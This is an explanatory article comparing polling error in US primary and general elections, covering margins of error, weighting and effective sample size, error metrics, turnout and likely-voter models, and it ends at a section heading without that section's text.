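# Why primary election polls miss by more than general-election polls, and what forecasters can learn from it

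## How election polls are made and how their error is counted

In a primary election, a party's supporters choose its candidate for an office. The winners of the primaries then face each other in the general election. Polls of US primaries miss the margin, which is the winner's share of the vote minus the runner-up's, by roughly two to four times as much as polls of general elections do.

### Who votes in a primary

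Each state sets its own rules about who may vote in a primary. The Election Assistance Commission's *Primary Election Types* (2025) lists 22 states that either hold open primaries, in which any registered voter may choose a party's ballot, or at least let voters without a party take part. Ten states and the District of Columbia hold closed primaries, which generally admit only the party's registered members (National Conference of State Legislatures, 2024). Thirteen states fall between these two types. The other five use different systems, and some of them put all candidates on one ballot and send the top two or four to the general election regardless of party.

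The rules matter to pollsters because the official list of registered voters shows who is eligible in a closed-primary state, while any registered voter might vote in an open-primary state such as Wisconsin.

*All Candidate Primaries, Open Primaries, and Voter Turnout* (Micatka, Tolbert and Boatright, 2024) puts average primary turnout at 20% of eligible voters nationwide. For general elections since 1980, USAFacts (2026) gives averages of 63% in presidential years and 48% in midterms, but these are based on what people told the census, and people overstate their voting. Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats' Blue Wave* (2026) cites a preliminary University of Florida count for November 2026 of 49% of eligible Americans, the second-highest midterm turnout since 1914.

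The 20% covers both parties' primaries, so a pollster who studies one of them is looking for a much smaller group. In Texas, about 12% of registered voters cast a ballot in the 2026 Democratic primary, up from about 7% in 2018, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Primary voters also skew old. In the 2024 primaries, the median voter was 65, and turnout was 36% among people aged 65 and over but 6% among those aged 18 to 34, according to the National Vote at Home Institute. The size of one party's primary electorate relative to the other's can also change a lot between cycles. ABC News' *Democratic enthusiasm in the 2026 primaries* (2026) found that Wisconsin's Democratic primary drew 0.72 times as many voters as the Republican one in 2022 and 1.61 times as many in 2026.

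### From a contact list to a published number

Marquette Law School in Milwaukee polls Wisconsin regularly. Its last poll before the state's 2026 Democratic primary for governor is a good example of how polls are made, because the school published its methods in some detail (Marquette Law School, 2026). The poll ran from July 22 to 27 and reached 407 people.

A pollster starts by drawing people at random from a list. Marquette used two lists. The first was the voter file, a list of registered voters bought through a vendor. Marquette's contractor, the research firm SSRS, divided the file into 90 strata (groups that it sampled separately) by available contact details, inferred party, media market and whether the person was likely to be a Trump voter. Sampling each group separately leaves less of the sample's makeup to chance. The voter file supplied 176 respondents. The other 231 came from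 a standing panel, whose members SSRS recruits mainly by picking postal addresses at random.

The people sampled then have to reply. Interviewers dialed each telephone number at most twice, and text messages invited some people to answer online instead. Most people ignore such calls and texts, and if those who answer differ from those who don't, the result is nonresponse bias. Getting replies was easier for Marquette because 254 of the 407 had already answered its previous poll earlier that month. Marquette Law School (2026) re-interviewed 59% of that poll's Democratic primary voters, a far higher rate than cold calls achieve.

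A poll's sample shrinks quickly when the pollster narrows it to one party's primary. The previous poll covered 838 registered voters, of whom 430 planned to vote in the Democratic primary, according to FOX6's *Marquette poll* (2026). The drop can be larger. Before the 2016 primaries, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, estimated that a national sample of 1,000 would include only about 350 Republicans. With 350 people, AAPOR (2015) noted, a candidate at 27% might really have anything from 22% to 32%, and one at 19% anything from 14% to 24%.

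The pollster then weights the responses, because respondents never match the electorate exactly. Some count as more than one person and others as less. If people under 45 make up 40% of the target but only 20% of the sample, each of them counts double. Marquette weighted its sample to match Wisconsin's registered voters as a whole on demographics, the 2020 presidential result and partisanship. Pollsters have no such benchmark for the people who will vote in next month's primary, because that group does not exist yet. Trussler's *Election Polling*, a university course text, calls this the fundamental challenge of polling.

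So the pollster also needs a likely-voter model, which is a rule for deciding which respondents to count as voters or how much weight to give each one. Marquette used one of the simplest rules for this poll, keeping the registered voters who said they would vote in the Democratic primary or already had.

A poll's reported lead also depends on how the pollster treats undecided voters. Marquette Law School (2026) reported results with and without "leaners", people who had no firm choice but leaned towards a candidate. Without leaners, the leading candidate had 38% and the runner-up 16%, a lead of 22 points. With leaners, the figures were 46% and 21%, a lead of 25. Another 14% leaned to nobody, and dropping them and rescaling the rest to 100% gives a lead of 29. All three leads come from the same 407 interviews, and the published margin of error does not reflect the choice between them.

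### The sampling margin of error

The plus-or-minus figure that pollsters print is the sampling margin of error. It covers only the luck of the draw, that is, how far a random sample of a given size might stray from the population if everything else went perfectly. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of error, and a range extending that far on either side of the poll's result contains the true value in about 95 samples out of 100. For example, if 58% of a sample approve of a governor and the margin is 3 points, the true figure is probably between 55% and 61% (AAPOR, *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval*, 2023). The margin is widest at *p* = 50%, and pollsters usually print that value for the whole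 poll. It is 4.9 points for 407 people, 3.1 for 1,000 and 2.2 for 2,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

Most readers care about the lead, though, and the printed figure does not apply to a lead. A common rule of thumb, which the Pew Research Center also gives, is to double it. The exact formula appears in Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*; Charles Franklin, as it happens, directs the Marquette poll. For two candidates with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ the margin on the lead is

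1.96 × √( (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n* )

The formula comes from scoring each respondent +1 for supporting the first candidate, −1 for supporting the second and 0 otherwise. The average score is the lead, *p*₁ − *p*₂. The average squared score is *p*₁ + *p*₂, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average score, which is the expression inside the inner brackets.

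In a poll of 407 respondents, one candidate might have 40% and another 30%. The sum of their shares minus the squared lead is 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69. Dividing by 407 gives 0.0017, and the square root of that is 0.041. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.081, so the lead is 10 points, plus or minus about 8.

Doubling the share's margin would have given 9.7. The doubling rule is exact only when two tied candidates split all the votes, and it overstates the margin more as other candidates and undecided voters take a larger share. One of Franklin's examples is a 2007 poll of 735 Republican primary voters in North Carolina, with Rudy Giuliani at 31% and Newt Gingrich at 25%. Doubling gives a margin of 7.2 points, which would make the 6-point lead a statistical tie. The correct margin is 5.4 points, which is smaller than the lead. A crowded field therefore reduces the sampling error on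 the lead between any two candidates, so this error doesn't explain why polls of crowded primaries go wrong.

If two polls have the same margin of error and separate samples, the margin of error on the change between them is 1.41 times that of either poll. This formula does not apply to Marquette's two July polls because 254 people were in both.

### Effective sample size

The formulas so far hold for a simple random sample in which everyone counts equally, but weighting makes some people count more than others. If a few people carry a lot of weight, the result depends heavily on who they happened to be. The loss of precision is usually expressed as the effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would give the same precision. A standard approximation, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.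 If 50 people have a weight of 1.5 and another 50 have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is 100² / 125, or 80.

One can also work backwards from a published margin. Marquette printed 6.6 points for its 407 respondents, where a simple random sample gives 4.9. The ratio is 1.36. Since margins shrink with the square root of the sample, the effective sample is 407 divided by 1.36 squared, or about 220. The margin on the lead in the worked example grows by the same factor, from 8 points to about 11, and a 10-point lead that had looked safe from sampling error no longer does. (Marquette calls the 1.36 its "design effect." Statisticians normally use that term for the ratio of variances, here about 1.85. Anyone who read 1.36 that way would expect a margin of 5.7, which is not what Marquette printed.)

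Not every pollster makes this allowance. State Navigate surveyed 1,085 people about the same primary in July and weighted the results, but *Wisconsin 2026 Statewide Democratic Primaries* (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.0 points, the same as for an unweighted random sample of that size. For the August follow-up of 1,473 people, *Wisconsin 2026 Democratic Primaries* (2026) gives 2.3 points, which is smaller than the margin for a simple random sample of that size.

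| Sample | Respondents | Simple random sample margin | Published margin | Effective sample implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marquette, early July, registered voters | 838 | 3.4 | 4.5 | about 470 |
| Marquette, early July, Democratic primary | 430 | 4.7 | 6.1 | about 260 |
| Marquette, early July, Republican primary | 399 | 4.9 | 6.5 | about 230 |
| Marquette, late July, Democratic primary | 407 | 4.9 | 6.6 | about 220 |
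| State Navigate, July, Democratic primary | 1,085 | 3.0 | 3.0 | about 1,070 |
| State Navigate, August, Democratic primary | 1,473 | 2.6 | 2.3 | about 1,800 |

The last row looks impossible unless the pollster has information beyond its interviews that justifies the extra precision. Either way, the two pollsters' printed margins measure different things, so comparing them is not a valid way to rank the polls. AAPOR holds that a sampling margin does not apply to online polls that anyone can volunteer for, because nobody knows how likely a given person was to end up in the sample. Some of these pollsters print a "credibility interval" instead, which looks the same but depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

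### Errors that the margin leaves out

Sampling error is only one source of polling error. Coverage error arises when the contact list omits people who will vote or includes people who can't. Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't, in ways that weighting fails to fix. Turnout error arises when the likely-voter model keeps the wrong respondents. Measurement error comes from the wording or order of the questions, or from differences between what people tell an interviewer and what they type into a form. Weighting error comes from targets that don't match the electorate. Late change occurs when people decide or change their minds after the interview.

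Nobody can compute these errors in advance, so researchers estimate their size by comparing old polls with results. Morris did this in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* for 10,443 general-election polls from 1998 to 2025. The error on the lead was larger than the theoretical margin in about 23% of the polls, instead of the expected 5%. AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy* gives a similar rule of thumb, that the true potential for error is probably about twice the reported margin.

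But some of that 23% is still sampling error. Morris's formula uses the raw number of respondents, without adjusting for weighting. If all those polls had lost as much precision to weighting as Marquette's did, 13% to 15% of them would have missed by more than the theoretical margin from sampling error alone. Most general-election polls probably lose less precision than that, so most of the excess seems to come from the other errors.

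### Four ways to state a miss

Forecasters can measure a poll's error once the votes are counted, but it's easy to quote a number without saying which kind of error it is.

The error on a candidate's share and the error on the margin can be very different. If a poll shows two candidates at 55% and 45% and the result is 52% to 48%, the poll missed each share by 3 points and the margin by 6. With only two candidates and nobody undecided, the error on the margin is always double the error on each share. In a primary with more candidates, there is no fixed relation. Suppose a poll shows the top two at 40% and 30%. If they finish at 45% and 35%, both shares are off by 5 points and the margin is exactly right. If they finish at 36% and 40%, the shares are off by 4 and 10 points and the margin by 14.

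A poll's error can be counted with its direction, as signed error, or by size alone, as absolute error. If polls of four races miss the margin by +2, −2, +4 and −12 points, where a plus means they overstated the leader's margin, the average signed error is −2. The average absolute error, which is what "average error" usually means, is 5. The average signed error shows whether polls lean one way, but it can be near zero even when individual polls miss badly. AAPOR (2022) found that polls of the 2020 presidential election did lean one way, overstating support for Joe Biden relative to Donald Trump. The Week's *The polls don't work* reports the size as 3.9 points in national polls and 4.3 in state polls, and describes it as an error in Biden's "support." These are signed errors on the margin, so the miss on Biden's own share was smaller.

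An error figure may also describe either single polls or an average of polls. If two polls miss by +6 and −6 points, their average absolute error is 6 points, but the average of the two polls is exactly right. If both miss by +6, their average is also off by 6. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between polls but keeps the error they share. In practice, polls share much of their error, and AAPOR says only that averages are likely to have "a little less error" than individual polls.

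There are two ways to average the size of the misses. Mean absolute error is the ordinary average of those sizes. Root mean square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. For the four races above, the mean absolute error is 5 and the root mean square error is 6.5, and almost all of the difference comes from the one 12-point miss. When errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, the root mean square error is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error.

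Average error and root mean square error are not comparable with a margin of error, which marks the edge of a 95% range and not a typical miss. If sampling were the only source of error, a poll with a margin of error of 11 points on the lead would miss by about 4.5 points on average. Conversely, an average error of 8 points on the lead corresponds to a root mean square error of 10 points and a 95% range of about 20 points either side of the lead.

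## How far primary polls miss compared with general-election polls

AAPOR has the longest record of how far primary polls miss. For the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries, its task force collected every public poll whose interviews ended in the last two weeks before a contest. The collection included 191 polls of 28 contests. In *AAPOR Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polls*, Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues scored each poll on the margin between the candidates who finished first and second.

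They compared their average with those AAPOR had calculated for earlier primaries. The last two columns of the table cover general-election presidential polls from the same years. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) also scored these over the last two weeks, in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*.

| Year | Primary polls | Polls whose leader won | Average error, primaries | Average error, general election, state polls | Average error, general election, national polls |
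|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 172 | 99% | 7.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 2004 | 129 | 100% | 7.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 2008 | 555 | 79% | 7.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 2012 | 95 | 64% | 8.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | 457 | 86% | 9.3 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 2020 | 191 | 81% | 10.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Primaries take place state by state, so state polls of the general election are the fairer comparison. In a simple average of the six cycles, primary polls missed by 8.3 points and state general-election polls by 4.2, a ratio of about two. The ratio was lowest in 2000 and 2016, at 1.6, and highest in 2012, at 2.6.

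The share of polls that had the winner ahead is a poor measure of accuracy because it depends on how close the races were. Nearly every primary poll in 2000 and 2004 had the winner ahead, perhaps, as Clinton and colleagues suggest, because those contests were less competitive. In the 2024 cycle, general-election polls for president missed by only 3.4 points on average, the second-lowest error in a database that starts in 1998, according to *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* (2025) on Silver Bulletin, forecaster Nate Silver's website. But only 63% of those polls had the right candidate ahead, because the race was close to a tie. Primary polls in the same cycle had much larger errors but had the winner ahead more often than usual, because Donald Trump led by so much.

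The average error in primaries rose in every cycle after 2004, though the 2020 average exaggerates the trend. It falls from 10.0 to 7.0 without South Carolina and the Super Tuesday states, where endorsements and withdrawals changed the race within days of the vote. The median error that year was 8.0, so a minority of very large misses pulled up the mean.

Other estimates are close to AAPOR's. For 2016, Bloomberg's *Ranking the 2016 Presidential Primary Polls and Predictions* reports an average error of 9.5 points across almost 400 polls, compared with AAPOR's 9.3 across 457. Political Wire quotes Silver's average for presidential primary polls as 9.3 points since 2000 and 9.7 in 2024. The 9.3-point average is about a point higher than AAPOR's for a similar period, probably in part because Silver's database includes polls from the last three weeks before a primary, rather than the last two.

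### Senate and governor primaries

Morris (2026) and Mary Radcliffe, a colleague at the polling site FiftyPlusOne, studied primaries for governor and the US Senate in 2014, 2016 and 2024, the years for which they had the most complete data. The margin between the two candidates who led the polls differed from the margin between them in the result by an average of 13.0 points. The average error ranged from 10.8 points in 2014 to 16.1 in 2024.

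Some of the largest misses came in races where the polls had the right winner. Before Nevada's 2024 Republican Senate primary, polls from the last three weeks had Sam Brown ahead by 18 points on average, and he won by 45. Joni Ernst led the polls by 16 points in Iowa's 2014 Republican Senate primary and won by 38. In Ohio's 2024 Republican Senate primary, polls had Bernie Moreno and Matt Dolan nearly tied, and Moreno won by 18. When the polled lead was under 10 points, the polls had the wrong candidate ahead in about a fifth of races.

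Morris also writes that misses of 20 points or more come about once in every ten races. That seems too low for an average error of 13 points. If errors follow a bell curve, that average implies a miss of at least 20 points in about 22% of races, or 11% in each direction. The one-in-ten figure probably counts only one direction, in which case misses of that size in either direction are about twice as common.

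### Why the ratio depends on the yardstick

Dividing these averages by a general-election figure takes some care, because the people who computed them made different choices. The table lists the main choices. It includes a figure from the polling website 538. *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* (2024) covers only competitive states that had counted nearly all their votes by three days after the election.

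| Source | Contests | Polls from the last | Margin scored | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and colleagues | Presidential primaries, 2020 | 2 weeks | Top two in the vote | 10.0 |
| Political Wire, quoting Silver | Presidential primaries since 2000 | 3 weeks | Top two | 9.3 |
| Morris | Senate and governor primaries, 2014, 2016, 2024 | 3 weeks | Top two in the polls | 13.0 |
| Pasek and colleagues | Senate general elections, 2020, 2022, 2024 | 2 weeks | Two-party | 6.0, 4.8, 3.3 |
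| Pasek and colleagues | Governor general elections, 2020, 2024 | 2 weeks | Two-party | 7.3, 5.0 |
| Silver Bulletin | Presidential general election, 2024 | 3 weeks | Top two | 3.4 |
| Silver Bulletin | Senate general elections, 2024 | 3 weeks | Top two | 4.1 |
| 538 | General election, competitive states, 2024 | 3 weeks | Margin of the election | 2.9 |

The choice of which two candidates to compare matters most. AAPOR uses the top two finishers, while Morris and Radcliffe use the top two in the polls. Suppose candidate A polls at 40%, B at 30% and C at 10%, and the result is A 45%, C 25%, B 20%. AAPOR would compare A with C. A's lead over C was 30 points in the polls and 20 in the result, an error of 10 points. Morris and Radcliffe would compare A with B. A's lead over B was 10 points in the polls and 25 in the result, an error of 15 points. In other cases, AAPOR's error would be larger.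 A forecaster can only use the Morris and Radcliffe method, since nobody knows before the vote who will come second.

Undecided voters also affect general-election and primary poll scores differently. Pasek and colleagues convert each general-election poll to two-party shares, which usually changes the lead only slightly. A lead of 46% to 42%, with 12% undecided or for others, becomes 4.5 points instead of 4. AAPOR scores primary polls on the published shares, so a poll at 30% to 20% counts as a 10-point lead, although the same conversion would make it 20. When undecided voters split in the same proportions as everyone else, a primary leader's margin grows and the poll gets a large error. Some of Nevada's 27-point miss may come from this.

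In their examples, Morris and Radcliffe also compare the result with an average of several polls, whereas AAPOR scores each poll separately. Averaging removes some error, so if the 13.0 describes averages too, individual polls of those primaries missed by even more.

The length of the window makes less difference, at least in general elections. In 2024 the average error was 3.3 points for polls from the last two weeks, 3.2 for the last week and 3.3 for the last few days. In the 2020 primaries the average error fell from 10.0 points for the last two weeks to 9.2 for the last week. The final polls of each contest had a larger average error, 10.9 points, but that average covers only 28 polls and gives a state with few polls the same weight as New Hampshire, which had 31.

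With those caveats, polls of Senate and governor primaries missed by 13.0 points, which is 2.2 times the error of Senate general-election polls in 2020 and 3.9 times their error in 2024. The gap is largest within 2024, when primary polls missed by 16.1 points and general-election polls missed by 3.3 for the Senate and 5.0 for governor. It is smallest when the 13.0 points are compared with the 7.3-point error of general-election polls for governor in 2020, a ratio of 1.8. AAPOR found that general-election polls that year had their largest error in the national popular vote in 40 years.

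Silver's database comes closest to a like-for-like comparison because it scores polls of presidential primaries by the same rules as polls of general elections for president, governor and Congress. The average error across all of them since 1998 is 5.9 points. The primaries raise that average, so the figure for general elections alone must be lower. If primary polls carry between 10% and 20% of the weight, the general-election average is between 5.0 and 5.5 points, and the 9.3-point average for primaries is 1.7 to 1.8 times as large. The gap was wider in 2024, when the average error was 9.7 points for presidential primaries, 3.4 for the presidential general election and 4.1 for Senate general elections.

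Primary polls miss by roughly two to four times as much as general-election polls, though presidential primaries are at or slightly below the low end of that range. The upper half comes from Senate and governor primaries, and from comparisons with a good year for general-election polls, such as 2024.

### Does low turnout explain the gap?

Low turnout is a common explanation for why primary polls miss by more. Silver Bulletin gives it as one of two reasons why primary polls do worst, along with voters having to choose among several candidates. If low turnout were the main cause, general elections with lower turnout should also have larger polling errors.

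Midterms offer a test of the turnout explanation, since their turnout is well below that of presidential years. *Report of Research on Polling Errors in Political Polls* (Sun, Enkhbold and colleagues, 2025), a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the two using 538's public file of polls. The average error was 5.1 points in the midterm years from 2010 to 2022 and 6.0 in the presidential years 2012, 2016 and 2020, the opposite of what the turnout explanation predicts. But the data included presidential primaries, which fall only in presidential years. Primary polls in those three cycles missed by about 9.4 points, so the difference would disappear if they made up about a fifth of the presidential-year polls. According to DataHub's *pollster ratings*, the file marks each poll as a primary or a general-election one, so anyone could check this. The safe reading is that midterm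 polls are no worse than presidential-year polls.

Pasek and colleagues found a similar pattern in signed errors, which show the direction of each miss. Polls overstated Democrats by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024, but the average signed error was only 0.1 points in the 2018 midterms and 0.6, towards Republicans, in 2022. They attribute this to occasional voters, more of whom turn out in presidential years. These voters are hard to reach, and pollsters find it hard to predict whether they will vote. Midterm electorates are smaller, and a larger share of them vote every time.

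General elections in odd-numbered years would be a further test, but they have too few polls for a separate average, so Silver Bulletin groups them with the following year.

Comparing races on the same ballot holds turnout nearly constant. In November 2024, the average error was 3.0 points in state presidential polls, 3.3 in Senate polls and 7.0 in House polls. The House average covers only 28 polls, but the 2020 figure was almost the same, at 7.1. Silver's early data, in a table HuffPost reproduced in 2010, showed a similar pattern, with error rising from national presidential polls through state presidential, Senate and governor polls to primaries. House polls miss by about as much as presidential primary polls did in the 2000s, so something other than turnout can evidently double a poll's error.

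Caucuses don't fit the explanation well either. They usually draw even fewer voters than primaries, but polls of the 2020 Iowa and Nevada caucuses missed by 4.6 and 6.3 points, both well under that year's average.

Academic studies of the question are inconclusive. Chen, Körtner and colleagues (2023), in *Electoral predictors of polling errors*, examined Senate general elections from 1990 to 2022. Their statistical model splits the error in each race into a bias that all its polls share and a scatter of the polls around that bias. The variance of the Republican share in a single poll is

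π(1 − π) / *n* + φ²

where π is the level of support that polls of the race measure on average, *n* is the sample size, and φ is the scatter beyond what random sampling produces. They then asked whether φ is smaller in races with higher turnout. It was, but with a lot of noise. In a later version with 6,375 polls of 318 elections, Chen (2025), in *Replication Data for: Electoral predictors of polling errors*, describes the association as weak.

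Even a strong association would have left open whether all polls of a low-turnout race tend to miss together, because the team related turnout to φ and not to the shared bias. They also didn't control for anything else about the race. Turnout in their elections ran from roughly 30% to 70%, above that of the average primary, so applying their result to primaries means extending it well beyond their data.

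Earlier findings, which Chen and colleagues review, are mixed on whether polls are more accurate when turnout is higher. Irving Crespi found in 1988 that this was true of US polls. Sohlberg and Branham found no significant relation across elections in 44 countries, while Daoust, also comparing countries, found a modest one in the same direction as Crespi's. In theory, high turnout could make polls either more or less accurate. It brings in people with weak preferences, who are hard to poll, but it also makes the electorate more like the population as a whole, which should help pollsters correct their samples.

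### Small electorates and unpredictable ones

Low turnout directly hurts polls by shrinking the sample, but the effect is modest. Suppose every presidential primary poll had an effective sample of 220, like Marquette's late-July poll, and errors followed a bell curve. An average error of 8.3 points would then correspond to a root mean square error of 10.4 points. In a race at 40% to 30%, sampling alone would produce a root mean square error of 5.6 points. Because the squares of independent errors add, raising the effective sample to 470, about what Marquette had for all registered voters, would reduce the total root mean square error to 9.6 points and the average error to about 7.7. This would close well under a point of a four-point gap.

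A poll's accuracy depends more on whether the pollster can tell who will vote than on how many people vote. Suppose voters over 50 favor candidate A by 20 points and younger voters favor B by 40. If the pollster expects younger voters to be 20% of the electorate, the poll shows A ahead by 8 points. If they actually make up 30%, A wins by 2. The poll misses the margin by 6 points, whether total turnout was 15% or 60%. Even a small electorate would be easy to poll if the same people voted every time.

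Primary electorates are small and unstable from one cycle to the next, and the 2026 primaries suggest that the instability causes more of the polling error. On one night in August, polls missed by about 20 points in two states. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, they had the left-wing candidate Francesca Hong 20 points ahead, but she lost by less than half a point. In Minnesota, they understated another progressive, Peggy Flanagan, by a similar amount. Wisconsin's Democratic primary was smaller than the Republican one in 2022 and much larger in 2026. Part of that shift may come from a shrinking Republican contest, but the previous primary was still a poor guide to this one. In Texas, Democratic turnout was clearly up on 2018. If small electorates were the main problem, 2026 should have been a relatively good year for polls of Democratic primaries.

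Two races are limited evidence, and low turnout also tends to be unpredictable. When only a fifth of eligible people vote, a number of newcomers too small to change the makeup of the electorate in a presidential election can change it.

### What else is different about a primary

Primary candidates share a party label, which probably matters at least as much as turnout. Most people voted the same way in 2024 as in 2020. Pasek and colleagues note that a pollster who knew exactly who would vote in 2024, and how they had voted last time, could have predicted the result almost perfectly. Past vote is therefore a strong weighting target in general elections.

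A primary offers no such anchor, because the same candidates have rarely faced each other before. Race, education, income and party identification predict fairly well whether someone will vote for a Democrat or a Republican, but they are much less useful for predicting which Democrat a voter will choose. As Morris points out, that choice depends more on ideology, the issues a voter cares about and who seems electable, and pollsters have few reliable weighting targets for those. With response rates now below 1%, polls depend heavily on weighting, which is less effective in primaries.

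The anchor may also make general-election polls look more accurate than their raw interviews justify. Silver Bulletin attributes part of the low error in 2024 to herding, meaning that pollsters avoid publishing results far from everyone else's. Pasek and colleagues tested for herding and found no evidence of it. They think the polls agreed because so many pollsters used past votes and partisanship in sampling and weighting. Under either explanation, pollsters had an anchor in the general election that they mostly lack in primaries.

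Primaries also have more candidates than general elections. A voter who likes three of them needs little reason to switch, and may abandon a favorite who seems to have no chance. General-election voters rarely face that choice. More candidates tend to mean more undecided voters and more withdrawals, both of which change the result after pollsters finish their interviews.

There is only weak evidence that cheap polls are also to blame. In the last two weeks of the 2020 primaries, 43% of polls were online and 24% used live telephone interviewers, and 21 of the 28 final polls were online. Clinton and colleagues found no evidence that accuracy depended on the interviewing method. Cheap polling could still be part of the problem, because the method is an imperfect guide to a poll's cost or quality. Tudor and Wall, cited by Chen and colleagues, studied more than 20,000 polls of 400 national elections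 and found that most of the variation in accuracy was between elections rather than between polls of the same election, which suggests that the race matters more than the pollster.

Forecasters can make up for some of what primary polls lack by adding other information. FiveThirtyEight's forecast for the 2016 presidential primaries combined state polls with national polls and endorsements from politicians. By Bloomberg's count, it missed the winners' margins by about 4.3 points, compared with 9.5 for the raw polls. Some of that improvement comes from combining many polls, and the forecast may have covered an easier set of contests. But endorsements are also the closest thing a primary has to a party label, since voters can learn from them which candidates are aligned with politicians they already trust.

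## Predicting who will vote

Pollsters can interview a representative sample and still get the lead wrong if they misjudge who will vote. *Can Likely Voter Models Be Improved?* (Pew Research Center, 2016) analyzes a survey of 2,424 registered voters taken before the 2014 midterms, in which Democrats led by 4 points in the vote for the House of Representatives. After the election, Pew checked the voter file to see which of these people had voted. Those who had voted favored Republicans by 3 points in the original interviews. Both leads come from the same answers, so the 7-point difference is due entirely to who voted. Of the people who had supported a Republican, 73% voted, compared with 61% of those who had supported a Democrat.

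### From a wrong electorate to a wrong lead

Suppose an electorate consists of two groups. Candidate A leads by *a* points in the first group and by *b* points in the second, where a negative number means that candidate B is ahead. If the first group casts a share *s* of the votes, A's overall lead is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

A pollster who measures both leads correctly but assumes a share *s*′ will publish *s*′ × *a* + (1 − *s*′) × *b*. Subtracting one from the other gives

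error in the lead = (*s*′ − *s*) × (*a* − *b*)

That is the error in the group's share times the difference between the groups' leads.

Suppose voters under 50 favor candidate A by 40 points and older voters favor candidate B by 20. A pollster who expects the younger group to cast 30% of the votes will show B ahead by 2 points (0.30 × 40 − 0.70 × 20 = −2). If the younger group actually casts 45%, A wins by 7 (0.45 × 40 − 0.55 × 20 = 7). The 9-point miss is the 15-point error in the younger group's share multiplied by the 60-point difference between the groups' margins, and interviewing more people would not reduce it.

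The same formula gives the error from including nonvoters in a poll. In Pew's 2014 sample, 37% of the registered voters did not vote, and for the totals to add up, they must have favored Democrats by about 16 points. Voters favored Republicans by 3, a difference of 19 points between the groups, so including the nonvoters shifted the margin toward Democrats by about 7 points (37% of 19).

In a general election, the groups that matter most are each party's past supporters, because they vote so differently. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, cites the Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted in the 2026 midterms. Those who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 backed Democrats for the House by 97% to 2%, and those who had voted for Trump backed Republicans by 91% to 7%. The two leads are 179 points apart, so each point of the electorate that a pollster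 wrongly moves from Harris voters to Trump voters shifts the overall lead by 1.8 points. In the primary example above, each point shifts it by only 0.6. But primary pollsters can be wrong about the groups' shares by many more points, since they have much less information.

The formula assumes that the poll correctly measures the lead within each group. If it doesn't, the total error also includes each group's assumed share times the error in its lead.

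### Asking people whether they will vote

The simplest likely-voter model, like Marquette's, keeps everyone who says they will vote, but many of those people don't. In 2014, 70% of Pew's registered voters said they would "definitely" vote, and 77% of that group did. So did 36% of those who said they would "probably" vote and 13% of those who said they probably wouldn't. Trussler gives similar figures for 2024 from the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey that checks its respondents against the voter file. In that survey, 68% of the "definitely" group voted, and only 78% of the people who said they had already voted had a record of doing so. Some people without a record probably voted but couldn't be found in the file, so the true figures are a little higher.

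Todd Rogers and Masahiko Aida summed up the problem in the title of a 2013 paper, *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*.

False claims about voting distort the lead only if the people who make them prefer different candidates from actual voters. They did in 2014, when people who said they would "definitely" vote favored Democrats by 2 points, so the question removed only 2 of the 7 points of error. In other years, false claims might not matter. Trussler found that the president's approval rating was almost identical among voters and nonvoters in 2020 but differed by 7 points in 2024. A pollster can't know in advance whether the two groups will differ.

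In a primary, the question hardly screens anyone out. In Marquette's early-July poll, it sorted 99% of the registered voters into one party's primary electorate or the other's, although only about a fifth of eligible people vote in an average primary.

### A cut-off score

Paul Perry of the polling firm Gallup developed a longer test in the 1950s and 1960s. Its seven questions cover how much thought people have given to the election, how closely they follow public affairs, whether they have ever voted in their precinct, how often they vote, whether they voted in the last presidential election, whether they intend to vote this time, and how they rate their chance of voting on a ten-point scale. Each answer that suggests someone will vote earns one point. People too young to have voted before get one or two extra points, and anyone who says they definitely won't vote gets zero.

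The pollster then forecasts turnout and keeps that share of the sample, starting with the highest scorers. Pew assumed that 60% of its registered voters would turn out. The 48% who scored 7 counted in full. Another 15% scored 6, but Pew needed only 12 more percentage points to reach 60%, so each counted as 0.8 of a person. Pew dropped everyone else, although 22% of the people who actually voted had scored 5 or less.

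The lead depends heavily on where the pollster sets the cut-off for likely voters. People who scored 7 favored Republicans by 6 points, while those who scored 5 or 6 favored Democrats. With the cut-off at 60%, the race was tied. Republicans led by 3 points at 50% and by 5 at 45%.

Even a perfect turnout forecast isn't enough to set the cut-off for likely voters, because people who answer polls vote more than other people. Turnout in 2014 was 36% of eligible adults, or about 50% of registered voters. A pollster who used 50% as the cut-off would have matched the true 3-point Republican lead, but only because two errors canceled out. It was the wrong cut-off for Pew's sample, in which 63% of people voted.

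In a primary, too many registered voters get the top score for it to be useful. Before the 2014 midterm, 48% of registered voters scored 7, whereas the 2026 Democratic primary in Texas drew about 12% of registered voters. A pollster cannot use the score to pick that 12% out of the 48%. Asking about the primary specifically would help only a little, because several of the questions are about voting habits in general. Turnout is also harder to forecast in a primary, and a forecast for Michigan in 2026 would have been badly wrong, because primary turnout there was about 40% above the previous record.

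### A probability for each respondent

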